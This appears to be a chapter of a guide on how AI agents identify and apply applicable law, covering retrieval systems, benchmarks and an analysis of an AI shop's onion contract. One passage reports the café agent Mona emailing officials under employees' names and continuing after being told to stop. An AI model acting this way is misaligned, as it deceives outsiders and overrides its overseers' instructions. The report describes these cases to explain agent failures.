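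Suppose an American hotel supplier owns a company in Spain, and the Spanish company's agent receives an order for towels from a hotel in Havana. The US rules on Cuba cover foreign companies that Americans own or control. Accepting the order without a US license would break those rules, but refusing it because of them would break the EU blocking statute. An agent that listed only Spain and Cuba would treat the order as an ordinary sale. An agent that also listed the United States but missed the blocking statute would refuse the order, believing this was the cautious choice.

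The Spanish company can still decline for an unrelated reason, such as having no towels left, because it would not be complying with the US embargo. The reason has to be genuine, however. In a 2021 case between an Iranian bank and a German telephone company, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company may end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that it was obeying the blocked US laws, the company has to prove otherwise. An agent's log entry reading "declined: Cuba embargo" could be evidence that the company was obeying them.

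The parties can seek an exemption from either set of rules. The European Commission can authorize a company to comply with the US rules if disobeying them would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's, and the US Treasury can license a transaction. Both require an application, so the agent can help by spotting the conflict before it answers the hotel.

### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs, the San Francisco company behind Claudius's shop, tested an agent under another country's permit rules in 2026. The company leased a café in Stockholm and had Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, manage it. Although the company and the model were American, the café needed Swedish permits because it served food in Sweden.

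Mona, the AI agent running Andon Labs' café, seems to have used the lease to work out which laws applied. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona turned the lease into a list of tasks, with food business registration and the landlord's approvals among the critical ones. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), Mona secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating after Andon Labs staff told it to work out the operational details itself. Because these are familiar requirements for a café and the address was fixed, the result doesn't show that Mona could have found an obscure ban or handled orders that each involved a new country.

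The outdoor seating application also shows how much depended on other people. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs' account that Mona, the agent, applied through a police website that did not require BankID, Sweden's electronic identification. Mona found the right authority and form, but the police needed a sketch of the street outside the café, and Mona invented one without ever having seen the street. The police sent the sketch back for revision, and the application later succeeded.

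Mona's dealings with the alcohol licensing department were worse. It sent emails in the name of an Andon Labs employee because it expected officials to answer a human faster. After someone told it to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name. Better knowledge of Swedish permit law would not have prevented this, because Mona was already contacting the right office and had been told directly to stop.

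Andon Labs formally employed the baristas itself, which kept some of the legal responsibility with humans. Mona still often messaged them outside working hours, contrary to Swedish workplace norms. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that Sweden's labor authorities had inspected the café and it had passed. Willison objected that police officers and suppliers had spent time correcting Mona's mistakes without agreeing to join an experiment, and argued that a person should review any action that affects outsiders before the agent takes it.

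## Searching statutes and regulatory databases

An agent that knows US federal law applies to a purchase still has to find the few relevant lines in a code of more than 30 million words. It usually relies on retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the best matches to a model. For the onion deal, the search would have had to find one short section of the agriculture title.

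### How a search works

Developers first have to collect the law in a form that software can process, which can be slow. For *RIRAG*, Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024) spent more than 300 hours standardizing 40 documents from Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone. Departments had used different formats, and the researchers also had to turn tables and figures into text.

If a law is missing from the collection an agent searches, no later step can find it. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) measured this limit in *GPBam*, using 81 practice cases for the German state exam in law. The model solutions cite 52 different provisions on average, about 39% of them from state law. A search of federal law alone could find at most 54% of the provisions. Adding Bavarian state law raised the maximum to 91%.

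*What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes STARA, a Stanford system for finding every provision on a topic. Sections of law make poor units for such a system, because some are a few words long and others run to tens of thousands. The developers therefore split the law into passages. They found that passages under 100 words often lacked context and that passages over 2,000 words were too complex for the model, so they aimed for about 1,000.

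Splitting a statute into passages can separate a rule from the words that give it meaning. A paragraph may be only part of a sentence that began several lines earlier. STARA therefore adds to each passage, where they exist, its headings, the definitions of its terms, the opening words of any list it belongs to, and later text that changes its meaning. For the onion ban, the software would have to fetch the definition of "board of trade" from the Commodity Exchange Act.

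Next, the software builds an index. A word index records which passages contain each word. BM25, a standard formula for ranking passages by the words they share with a query, scores a passage higher for sharing a rare word, such as "onions", than a common one, such as "sale". A meaning index stores an embedding for each passage. An embedding is a list of numbers, computed by a model so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. A meaning index can match "tenant" with "lessee", which a word index can't.

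Many systems search both indexes and merge the results. In a common method that Zubaer and colleagues use, a passage in position *r* on a list gets 1/(60 + *r*) points, and the software ranks passages by their totals. This favors passages that rank fairly high on both lists, so it can push down an obscure ban that ranks high on only one. Suppose the onion ban ranks first in the search by words but is missing from the results of the search by meaning. It gets 1/61, or about 0.016 points. An irrelevant passage in 50th place on both lists gets 2/110, or about 0.018, and ranks above the ban. An agent looking for bans should therefore also read the top results of each list separately.

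The model then reads the highest-ranked passages, often only ten. Some systems reorder the results before this step, but *Generative Chinese Statute Retrieval* (2026) points out that reordering cannot recover a statute the first search missed.

### Recall and precision

Researchers judge a search by two measures:

recall = relevant provisions found ÷ all relevant provisions

precision = relevant provisions found ÷ all provisions returned

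Suppose three provisions govern a deal and a search returns ten provisions, including two of those three. The search's recall is 67% and its precision is 20%. Researchers often report "recall at 10", which counts only the first ten results.

Recall usually matters more than precision in a legal check, because a missed ban can lead the deployer to break the law, while an irrelevant result gives the agent more to read. Precision still matters, because a model that reads many loosely related rules may refuse a lawful deal.

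Even high recall can leave an agent with an incomplete answer. An agent asked about a film box office contract from early 2011 would need the ban, the definitions in the Commodity Exchange Act and the note giving the ban's effective date. If a search has an independent 90% chance of finding each provision, it finds all three about 73% of the time (0.9³). With ten provisions, the figure falls to 35%.

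Real misses are seldom independent. For example, a collection without state law misses every state provision at once. If a single fault caused all the misses, the search would find all three provisions 90% of the time and none 10% of the time. An agent would then find it harder to notice the gap, because it would have no partial result as a clue.

### Where an agent can look

Governments publish much of their law online for free. The eCFR is a frequently updated edition of US federal regulations. EUR-Lex is the EU's official database of its law, and legislation.gov.uk is the British government's. All three let software download the law in a structured format, but they differ in how current and complete they are.

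| Source | Access for software | How current it is | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Code | Free structured files | Updated after new laws, with a delay | Regulations, state and city law |
| eCFR | Free structured files and direct queries | Updated almost daily | Private standards that regulations refer to |
| State codes | Differs by state | Differs by state | Regulations, often published separately |
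| City codes | Often only web pages run by private publishers | New ordinances may wait for the next update | Many are absent from research platforms |
| EUR-Lex | Free structured files and direct queries | Combined texts can lag behind amendments and have no legal force | Full text of many national laws that carry out EU directives |
| legislation.gov.uk | Free structured files and direct queries | Lists known amendments that editors have yet to apply | Most local bylaws |

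State law is harder to collect than federal law. Hariri and Ho found no easy way for researchers to get a complete, structured set of state statutes, so they built one with 2.2 million sections and 268 million words. City law may be harder still. RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the codes that STARA covers: the U.S. Code, federal regulations, the statutes of all 50 states, and one city code, San Francisco's. An agent that searched only that collection would not find New York City's license rule for street vendors.

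Copyright is rarely the main obstacle to using the text of a law. US federal statutes and regulations are in the public domain, and the EU and Britain allow people to reuse theirs. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that copyright didn't even cover the annotations in Georgia's official code, because the legislature counted as their author. Commercial publishers can still hold copyright in the notes they write themselves, and their websites' terms may forbid automated copying.

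An agent also needs the version of the law in force on the date of the deal. The official PDF of the onion ban in the U.S. Code carries a digital signature from August 2025. The signature shows that nobody has altered the file, but Congress could have amended the law since then.

Even a current code can contain expired rules. Vermont's unemployment law still includes a rule for benefit years that began between January 1988 and March 1993, next to the rule that replaced it. Afane and colleagues found that STARA listed a similar expired rule from Michigan, which covers only benefit years before October 2000, among the state's methods. According to *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), some newer legal agents check both jurisdiction and date before they answer.

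### Why a search can miss an obscure ban

A search can miss a relevant statute because the agent describes a specific deal while the statute describes a category of deals. An agent planning the onion contract might search for "lock in a price now for January", but the ban covers contracts "for future delivery". The two phrases share only the word "for", which is too common to help. An embedding model might connect them if its training included enough text about commodity trading, but it might also place the query closer to provisions on farm price supports or government food purchases.

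The onion ban is easier to find than many others because the agent and the statute would both use the rare word "onions". The US ban that affects the German candy shop is harder to find because the shop's order form mentions chocolate eggs and toys, whereas the ban refers to confectionery with a nonnutritive object embedded in it. A word search for "chocolate egg toy" might find nothing useful.

The way developers split the law into passages can make this worse. The onion ban is two sentences long, and a system that uses passages of about 1,000 words may combine it with neighboring sections on penalties for commodity traders. The embedding would then mostly reflect those penalties.

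In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between ordinary and statutory wording. One of their two tests has 6,853 yes-or-no questions about state housing law, taken from a database that legal researchers had compiled by hand. The average word overlap between a question and its statute was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 for a widely used set of ordinary web questions.

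Searches often missed relevant statutes even though they were limited to the correct state's law. BM25 put at least one relevant statute in the top ten for 41% of questions, and an embedding model called E5-large-v2 did so for 51%. BM25 found all the listed statutes for only 18% of questions, and E5-large-v2 for 24%. These last two figures are probably too low, because not every question required all of its listed statutes.

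The other test used bar exam questions, which describe events without naming the legal topic. Recall at 10 was 5% for BM25 and 7% for the embedding model. This test mostly involved court decisions, but its questions look more like an agent's plans than the housing questions do.

The German exam cases gave a similar result with statutes. The best search found 24% of the provisions in the model solutions when it could return 50 passages, and under 10% when it could return ten. The limit partly explains the second figure, because ten passages could cover only about a fifth of the 52 provisions. An agent that reads only ten results in a complicated case will therefore miss most of the law, however well the software ranks them.

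### Why some retrieval scores look better

Scores are much higher on ObliQA, a set of 27,869 questions about Abu Dhabi's financial rules. Gokhan and colleagues reported that BM25 reached 76% recall at 10 and the best embedding model reached just under 80%. Experts at the regulator checked 991 of the questions and found all of them realistic.

However, GPT-4 wrote each question while looking at the passages that answer it, so the questions tend to use the rulebook's own terms, an advantage that an agent's plans lack. A compliance officer who already knows those terms might get similar results, but an agent that knows only what its deployer wants to buy probably would not.

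The original test also drew training and test questions from some of the same documents, so a search model could have already seen the right passages. In *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Deußer, Pillai and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with separate documents for training and testing. BM25 then scored 68% and E5-large-v2 scored 76%. Their own system, which combined BM25 with a model they had trained to match questions with passages, scored 77%.

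That system started from LegalBERT, a model trained on legal text, which scored only 26% before the researchers adapted it for search. Training on legal text is evidently not enough to make a model good at finding the passage that answers a question. The test set came from just two documents, so the system's small lead over E5-large-v2 may not hold for other rulebooks.

### Turning a plan into legal questions

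A model can restate a planned act in legal terms before searching. For the onion deal, the resulting questions might be whether any law restricts contracts for future delivery of farm products, and whether the parties need a license to settle a contract by paying the price difference.

Zubaer and colleagues had a model turn each German case into three to five legal concepts or questions, then searched with those. Recall at 50 was three times as high as when they searched with the raw text of the case.

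Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 identify the legal issues in each question and suggest rules that might apply, then appended its output to the search query. On the housing questions, recall at 10 rose by ten points for BM25 and two points for E5-large-v2. On the bar exam questions, it rose by six points for BM25 and nine for E5-large-v2. Merely paraphrasing the bar exam questions did not help and sometimes lowered recall slightly, so the gain seems to come from the added legal ideas.

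Rewriting a question once before searching may not be enough to find all the relevant statutes. *LegalMALR* (2026), which covers questions from the Chinese public, argues that a layperson's question can have several plausible legal readings that involve different statutes. Its system has several agents rewrite the question from different legal perspectives.

Rewriting can miss obscure bans because the model has to generate a question about the right kind of law. Without the information that governments sometimes ban futures in a single product, it may write excellent questions about food safety and sales tax but miss the ban. A fixed checklist question about special laws on the goods would reduce this risk. The agent should also search for the name of the goods alone, because a search for "onions" requires no legal insight.

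An agent should match the form of its query to the index it is searching. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), keyword-style queries produced the highest rate of unhelpful results, 38%. The paper suggests that search models built for natural language still handle such queries poorly. An agent can avoid the problem by sending single words to a keyword index and full questions to a semantic index.

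An agent can also guess the citation and then fetch the text. When Hariri and Ho had models reason step by step and name the relevant sections of state unemployment law, recall within the top five guesses was 0.93. With this method, the model only has to remember the citation, and a wrong guess does little harm if the agent reads the section. Models will probably be less accurate for provisions that few people write about.

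### Following references between laws

A search result is often only the start of a chain. An agent that finds the onion ban should open the definitions it borrows.

The criminal penalty for breaking the national park rule about noisy pets is in a separate statute. An agent that starts with the rule therefore needs an index of the other laws that refer to it.

An agent can also find statutes through court decisions. Zubaer and colleagues indexed 38,966 short summaries of points from Bavarian court decisions, most written by a legal publisher's editors. Each comes with a list of the provisions involved. Software can match a planned act to a summary of how a court applied the law, then fetch the listed provisions. This approach cannot help with a ban that no court has applied.

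### Reading a whole code in advance

A developer can have a model read the entire statutory code once and list every prohibition in it. The agent then checks each planned act against this list instead of searching the code again for each deal. STARA was built to survey codes in this way.

A user first describes which provisions count as relevant, and a model turns the description into detailed criteria. A broad keyword filter reduces the code to several thousand candidate passages, or the user can skip the filter and include everything. A model (Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters in the published tests) reads each candidate with its added context, decides whether it is relevant, explains why, and extracts details such as the penalty.

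Surani and colleagues used STARA to list federal crimes, and it identified 1,983 sections of the U.S. Code. After the researchers removed outdated and mistaken entries from Canaparo and colleagues' count, 1,469 sections remained. STARA found 99.8% of these, along with 514 new ones. In a random sample of 50 results, 98% were correct. STARA also identified reports that Congress requires from agencies, with 99.5% recall and 96% precision, and San Francisco's city commissions, with 100% recall and 94% precision.

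These figures are impressive but somewhat uncertain. Precision on the crimes was estimated from a sample of only 50, so the true figure could be as low as about 90%. Recall is harder to judge, because Canaparo and colleagues found their crimes by searching for common penalty phrases, and STARA's filter also uses keywords. A crime with unusual wording could be missing from both lists.

The added context greatly improved precision. When the model read raw passages with only basic instructions, it still found 99% of the known crimes, but only 58% of its results were correct. The main difficulty was distinguishing crimes from similar provisions, such as civil penalties.

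The model was less reliable at describing the crimes. Even with full context, it described the forbidden conduct, severity and penalty completely and correctly in only 76% of sampled cases. An agent should therefore use such a list to find sections that might apply, then read the sections themselves.

For the onion deal, this approach would have a clear advantage over similarity search because the agent would not need to think of the words "future delivery". It could read the roughly 2,000 entries in batches, and one of them would presumably mention contracts for onions.

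A list of crimes would work less well for the chocolate eggs. Shipping adulterated food is a federal crime, but a separate provision classes candy with an embedded toy as adulterated, so the list's entry for the crime might not mention toys. A developer building a shop agent would need to ask for every provision that restricts what people may sell, import or agree to, including definitions and civil bans. Nobody has published accuracy figures for a list that broad.

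STARA is fast and inexpensive enough to rerun when laws change. It searched San Francisco's code and nearly 16,000 city resolutions for commissions in 20 minutes, at a computing cost of $0.86. Two city employees searched part of the code for about two hours. One found 60% of the known commissions there, and the other found 86%. Searching state law takes longer. In the later fifty-state test, a survey on a single question took about 3.3 hours, or 50 minutes with several tasks running at once.

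Ordinary web research is a poor substitute for searching statutes directly. Surani and colleagues asked two research agents from early 2025 to list all federal crimes, running each three times. In its best run, Google's Gemini Deep Research found 14% of the known sections, and OpenAI's Deep Research found 4% in its best run. Those products write reports from a selection of sources, so they might do much better on a question about one contract. But an agent cannot assume that a long research report covers every relevant law.

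### Commercial legal research tools

Lawyers pay for research tools that combine large legal databases with language models. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, an early test of these tools, *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh and colleagues, found that those built on retrieval hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, even though vendors had marketed some of them as free of hallucinations.

Later tests have also measured what such tools leave out, which matters more to an agent looking for bans. When Surani and colleagues included Westlaw's AI survey tool in their test on federal crimes, it found 7% of the known sections and cited 121 provisions that do not exist.

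In 2026, Afane and colleagues tested similar tools from Westlaw and its rival Lexis on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance.

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard retrieval system from an earlier test | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 94% | 89% |

Lexis+ AI answered 64% of questions correctly, and Westlaw AI answered 58%. But Lexis+ AI would be more dangerous for an agent looking for bans, because it missed 71% of the provisions that existed, while Westlaw AI missed 9%. Half of Westlaw AI's positive answers were wrong, though. In 20 cases, for example, it wrongly reported that a state could deduct food stamp debts from unemployment payments, often because the state had a similar rule about child support.

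The comparison favors STARA because some of the researchers had helped develop it and because they corrected the answer key only where it disagreed with STARA. A corrected key would also raise the commercial tools' scores, though probably not enough to match STARA's. In a smaller check of three questions, 7 of STARA's 9 apparent false alarms were correct, compared with 5 of Westlaw AI's 47.

The results also depend on the query. Westlaw AI allowed only 300 characters per query, which left little room for definitions. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, half of its answers to 24 questions changed, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. An agent should therefore ask about a few jurisdictions at a time.

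STARA is a good system, but it still had 69 misses. Of these, 24 came from two questions, mainly because the keyword filter excluded the wording that states had used. Others occurred because states had put the rule in a regulation or policy document, and STARA searched only statutes.

An answer can cite a real source and still be wrong. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that a public tracker lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and that in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for a point it does not support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should check whether the source supports the specific claim in the relevant jurisdiction and on the relevant date.

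Automatic scores can hide this problem. When Deußer and colleagues gave a model no passages, its answers scored within 0.011 of the full retrieval system's on a common 0-to-1 measure of answer quality, even though they cited nothing and misstated duties. A deployer choosing a research tool should therefore ask for its recall on known provisions, since an answer-quality score may reveal little about whether the tool found the law.

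Finding the right text also helps with some tasks more than others. Retrieved statutes raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the housing questions by almost 24 percentage points. In the German exam test, giving models nearly all the provisions they needed raised their essay scores by only 2 to 6 points out of 100.

### What an empty search means

An index that searches by meaning almost always returns something, because some passage is always nearest to the query, even if it is irrelevant. So when an agent reports that it found no ban, a model has usually read several results and judged that none applied.

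Models are often bad at recognizing that none of the available options is correct. *Commit or Abstain?* tested this with a multiple-choice exam on what US court decisions stand for. In 1,670 questions, the researcher replaced the correct answer with a similar but wrong one, so that "none of these" became correct. Six inexpensive language models picked a wrong answer 38% to 86% of the time. An agent that made this mistake with statutes might refuse a lawful deal because of an irrelevant ban, or rely on an irrelevant permission and stop searching.

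Jev, a more cautious model that returns a probability for each option instead of text, picked a wrong decision in only 30% of those questions. But it answered "none" in 26% of the questions that did have a correct option, while the language models did so in fewer than 8%. If an agent checking a contract made this second error, it would dismiss a ban that its search had found.

Even if the model reads perfectly, the value of an empty search depends on recall. Suppose that a law forbids a share *p* of the unusual deals an agent checks, that the search finds the relevant ban with probability *r*, and that it never flags a lawful deal. After an empty search, the chance that a ban exists is:

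*p*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)]

If 5% of the deals are forbidden and the search has 90% recall, an empty result reduces the chance of a ban from 5% to about 0.5%. With 24% recall, as in the best search of the German exam cases, the chance falls only to 3.8%, although the agent's log looks the same in both cases.

Published recall figures probably overstate *r* for obscure prohibitions, because researchers can measure recall only on provisions that someone has already found, and those tend to be easier to find. Even experts can overlook many provisions. In a study by Afane and colleagues, STARA found 135 valid entries that US Labor Department lawyers had left out of their tables of state unemployment law. The researchers did not recheck provisions that both STARA and the lawyers had marked as absent, so both may have missed others.

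A second search is less likely to find a ban that the first one missed if it uses the same collection and similar words. Two independent searches with 70% recall each would both miss a ban 9% of the time, but two that fail for the same reason would miss it 30% of the time. An agent could make the second search more independent, for example, by checking a prepared list of prohibitions after a similarity search, or by searching regulations after statutes.

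The agent should also record what it searched. Zubaer and colleagues warned the models in their instructions that a provision might apply even if it was missing from the search results. A log entry that reads "no legal issues found" hides that uncertainty. A more useful entry would list the databases and their dates, the queries, and what the agent did not search. For a shop in San Francisco, the entry might show that the agent searched federal statutes and the California code but not the city code or federal regulations.

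## Applying a legal provision to a planned act

An agent that finds the text of the onion ban still has to work out whether the ban covers the contract it is about to make. A close reading of the Onion Futures Act suggests that it does not ban the deal Anthropic described, although Anthropic wrote that the Act "very specifically bans contracts of this nature". A much less famous rule probably did forbid the deal.

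### From text to answer

Lawyers apply a provision to an act in a fairly fixed order, and an agent can do the same.

1. List the elements.
2. Fetch the legal definition of each term.
3. Match each element to a fact, and mark it as met, not met or unknown.
4. Check the exceptions, including any inside the definitions.
5. Look for other provisions that the same facts trigger.

If one element clearly fails, the provision does not apply and the agent can stop analyzing it. If every element is met, a single exception can still exempt the act. If the agent doesn't know whether an element is met, it should ask someone who knows the relevant fact.

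Whether a legal definition uses "includes" or "means" can affect what it covers. In the Commodity Exchange Act, "contract of sale" *includes* sales, agreements of sale and agreements to sell, so the term might also cover other arrangements. "Board of trade" *means* any organized exchange or other trading facility, so the term is limited to those.

The last step is easy to skip because an agent that has ruled out the one law it was checking may treat the whole legal question as settled.

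### Testing the onion ban

The ban, in Title 7 (Agriculture) of the U.S. Code, has three elements to test: a sale of onions, future delivery, and a connection with a U.S. board of trade.

It is doubtful whether the engineer's deal was a sale of onions. Seymour Cash, the shop's AI chief executive, wrote terms under which the shop and the engineer would only settle a price difference in cash. But the deal could still be a sale in the legal sense, because the Act treats a stock index future as a contract of sale for future delivery even though the parties settle it in cash.

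Section 1a(27) defines "future delivery" only by excluding "any sale of any cash commodity for deferred shipment or delivery". A farmer who agrees in spring to deliver a crop in the fall therefore has not made a futures contract. This exclusion would also seem to apply if the shop had promised to deliver actual onions in January.

But section 1a(9) excludes onions from the definition of "commodity". Under a literal reading, a sale of onions cannot be a sale of a "cash commodity", so the exception to the onion ban might not protect ordinary onion sales. A court might well reject such a strange result, but an agent that skipped the definition of "commodity" would miss the problem.

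The ban's board-of-trade requirement seems not to be met. An organized exchange is a kind of trading facility, so the requirement depends on whether the office chat was a trading facility. Section 1a(51) of the U.S. Code defines a trading facility as a system in which multiple participants can make trades, either by accepting bids or offers that are open to multiple participants or through software that matches bids automatically. Providing an electronic system on which two parties can negotiate a deal by exchanging messages does not by itself make someone the operator of a trading facility.

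That fairly describes an office Slack channel where an engineer asks for a price and an agent replies. The answer would be less clear if the shop had run a channel where staff posted onion offers for any colleague to accept, but nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it did.

### The rule on swaps

The phrase "exchange difference" in Cash's terms should have prompted a different question, namely whether the contract was a swap. A contract to exchange payments based on something's price, without buying the thing itself, usually is a swap.

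One branch of the statutory definition of a swap, section 1a(47)(A)(iii), closely fits the onion deal. It requires a contract for future payments based on the value of commodities, other economic interests or "property of any kind". The contract must shift the financial risk of a change in that value from one party to the other without also transferring ownership of the asset. The payment in the onion deal depended on the price of onions in January, so the shop would bear the risk of a price rise and the engineer the risk of a fall. The shop would not transfer onions to the engineer.

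Neither of the two exclusions from the definition that look relevant seems to apply. The first covers contracts of sale of a commodity for future delivery, which the Act regulates separately as futures, but onions are not a "commodity" under the Act. The second covers sales of a nonfinancial commodity for later delivery if the parties intend to settle physically, but these parties intended to settle in cash.

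The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures and most swaps, discussed onions in the explanation accompanying its 2011 final rule, *Agricultural Commodity Definition*. The agency notes that a swap may be based on something that is not a "commodity" and concludes that onion swaps "would seem to be permissible". The rule itself leaves onions out of the definition of "agricultural commodity".

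The ordinary meaning of words is a poor guide here. In the same document, the CFTC counts beer, honey and plywood as agricultural commodities. An agent relying on everyday usage would probably make the mistakes of including onions and leaving out plywood.

An agent that stopped reading at "permissible" and approved the contract would probably be making a mistake, because the CFTC was discussing whether onion swaps can lawfully exist, not who may enter into them. Section 2(e) of the Commodity Exchange Act makes it unlawful for anyone except an "eligible contract participant" to enter into a swap, unless they do so on, or under the rules of, a board of trade that the CFTC has designated as a contract market.

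The well-known onion ban applies only to contracts made on a board of trade, while the obscure section 2(e) exempts swaps made on a designated board of trade. Making the deal privately in the office chat therefore seems to have taken it outside the onion ban and brought it under section 2(e).

### Who may enter into a swap

Under section 1a(18), an individual is an eligible contract participant if they have more than $10 million invested on a discretionary basis, or more than $5 million if they make the contract to manage the risk of something they own or are reasonably likely to own. An engineer who really planned to buy onions might meet the risk-management condition, but would still need more than $5 million invested this way.

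A company qualifies if it has total assets of more than $10 million, or if it has a net worth of more than $1 million and makes the contract in connection with its business. Anthropic would easily qualify, but it is unclear from the published account whether the shop's contract would have bound Anthropic or its partner, Andon Labs.

Section 2(e) applies to each party separately, so one rich party does not make the swap lawful for a poorer one. If the engineer did not qualify, the engineer would have broken the rule by accepting the shop's terms. The company behind the shop might not have broken section 2(e) itself, but its agent would have drafted an unlawful contract for a customer. A separate part of the Act covers people who willfully help others violate it.

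| Rule | Element | Fact | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onion ban | Contract for the sale of onions | The shop pays or receives only a price difference | Doubtful |
| Onion ban | Future delivery | January, but the shop delivers nothing | Doubtful |
| Onion ban | On or subject to the rules of a board of trade | Private messages in an office chat | Apparently not |
| Section 2(e) | A swap | Payment depends on onion prices, and no ownership passes | Apparently yes |
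| Section 2(e) | Not on a designated contract market | Private messages in an office chat | Yes |
| Section 2(e) | A party is not an eligible contract participant | The engineer's investments are unknown | Probably |

### Other provisions and remaining doubts

Section 2(c)(2)(D) is one of several other provisions to check against the same facts. It restricts some retail commodity deals in which the customer trades with borrowed money or puts down only a fraction of the value. It does not seem to apply, because onions do not legally count as a commodity and nobody lent the engineer anything.

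A reporting duty might apply even if both parties were rich enough. Section 2(a)(13)(G) requires each swap to be reported to a registered data repository and sets no minimum size, so on its face it would cover a swap on $260 worth of onions.

An agent should also check state gambling law, because courts have long treated some contracts that pay only a price difference as bets. It would have to read federal law too, which overrides state gambling law for some derivatives.

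The conclusion about section 2(e) is not certain. In 2012 the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, issued a joint rule on what counts as a swap, *Further Definition of "Swap," "Security-Based Swap," and "Security-Based Swap Agreement"*. The regulators treat some customary consumer and commercial arrangements as outside the definition. A lawyer for the engineer could argue that a small favor between a shop and its customer is one of these arrangements. That argument needs an answer, though it looks weak because the deal was a separate bet on a price, not a purchase from the shop.

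The CFTC's own view of onion swaps is also tentative. It is worded as what "would seem" to be the case, and it appears in the explanation of a rule on a different subject. The classification of onions mattered in 2011 mainly because the Dodd-Frank Act generally banned swaps in agricultural commodities unless the CFTC allowed them. Under 17 CFR 35.1, people may now enter into agricultural swaps on the same terms as any other swap, so section 2(e) applies whether or not onions are agricultural.

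An agent could therefore fairly answer that the onion ban probably does not apply, but that the contract is probably a swap and the engineer probably may not enter into it privately. That is enough reason to hold the contract until a lawyer has looked at it, but not to tell the engineer that federal law bans the deal because it involves onions.

### Why the reason matters

Cash canceled a contract that was probably unlawful, but the colleague who objected cited the wrong law. That mistake matters because the legal reason for canceling determines what the agent should do next.

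Changing the commodity would not solve the legal problem if the agent, believing that onions are the cause, offered the engineer the same terms on potatoes. Potatoes have no ban like the one on onions, but section 1a(9) lists them as a commodity. The new contract would still be a private agreement to pay a price difference, so it would still look like a swap.

The opposite mistake is to refuse a lawful deal. If the shop bought 400 pounds of onions and handed them to the engineer in January for $260, the contract would not involve a board of trade. It would also transfer real onions, so it would not fit the part of the swap definition that covered Cash's version. Shops routinely make fixed-price agreements like this.

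The engineer may have asked for exactly that. The original request, as Anthropic quotes it, was for onions in January at "a price locked in now". Cash instead proposed that the engineer buy elsewhere and settle the difference. On this reading, the shop could probably have met the request lawfully, but the agent changed it into something probably forbidden. A legal check on the request alone would have missed the problem, so an agent needs to check the final terms.

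A test that scored only whether the agent stopped would count the onion episode as a success, because the agent stopped after the colleague's warning. To find out whether an agent can apply the law, testers should also score which provision it named and which element it relied on. They could then change one fact at a time, such as replacing the cash payment with a delivery of onions, and see whether the answer changes when it should.

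### Following definitions and cross-references

The analysis above depends on seven definitions: contract of sale, future delivery, commodity, board of trade, trading facility, swap and eligible contract participant. If an agent read each correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would read all seven correctly about 70% of the time. Not every misreading would change the conclusion, but missing the exclusion for two-party messages would.

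Software can collect some of the necessary text automatically. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) describes a system for answering bar exam questions on Japan's Civil Code, which has 725 articles. When its search finds an article that cites another, the system adds the cited article to the results. This typically expands the results from 10 articles to between 11 and 17 and brings in relevant articles that share little wording with the question.

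That method relies on explicit citations, which the onion ban mostly lacks. The ban refers to the whole Commodity Exchange Act without naming a section. The definition of "board of trade" uses the term "trading facility" without citing that term's definition, which comes 45 paragraphs later. A system for this kind of statute would have to treat every defined term as a link to its definition.

Even that would not lead from the onion ban to section 2(e), because the ban does not contain the word "swap". The agent has to recognize from the facts that the contract may be a swap, then look up which provisions use that term. The last step of the method therefore starts again from the facts instead of from the provision the agent already has.

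### How well models apply a statute they can read

Current models can easily find what a rule says when they have its text. When researchers supplied the relevant text, models answered nearly every question about Mexican regulations correctly. Applying a statute to a set of facts takes more steps, and researchers have studied it most closely in tax law.

The standard test is SARA, the Statutory Reasoning Assessment, which Holzenberger and colleagues released in 2020. Each case describes a taxpayer in a few sentences, and the model works out how much tax the person owes or whether a claim about the tax is true. The statute is nine sections of the US federal tax code. The researchers edited them to be self-contained and unambiguous, according to *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025). SARA therefore leaves out two difficulties in the onion case: finding the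 other provisions and dealing with unclear ones. It also covers only one field of law, a limit that *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning* (2025) acknowledges.

*Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) reports that in 2023 Blair-Stanek and colleagues found that GPT-3 made clear reasoning errors on SARA, and that the errors were worst on synthetic statutes. Researchers write synthetic statutes for a test so that a model cannot have learned them in training. Sadowski and Chudziak tested six newer models on 91 of the SARA tax calculations, and four of the six came within 10% of the correct tax in 89% to 97% of cases.

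Ten percent is a generous margin for a tax bill. With a margin of 1%, the same four models scored between 81% and 90%. The other two, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored only 30% and 18% even with the 10% margin. The answer format may explain part of the gap, because Sadowski and Chudziak allowed only a single number and these two models, unlike the other four, did not reason step by step before replying. A deployer that wants a one-word verdict from a legal check should probably let the model work through the provision's elements first.

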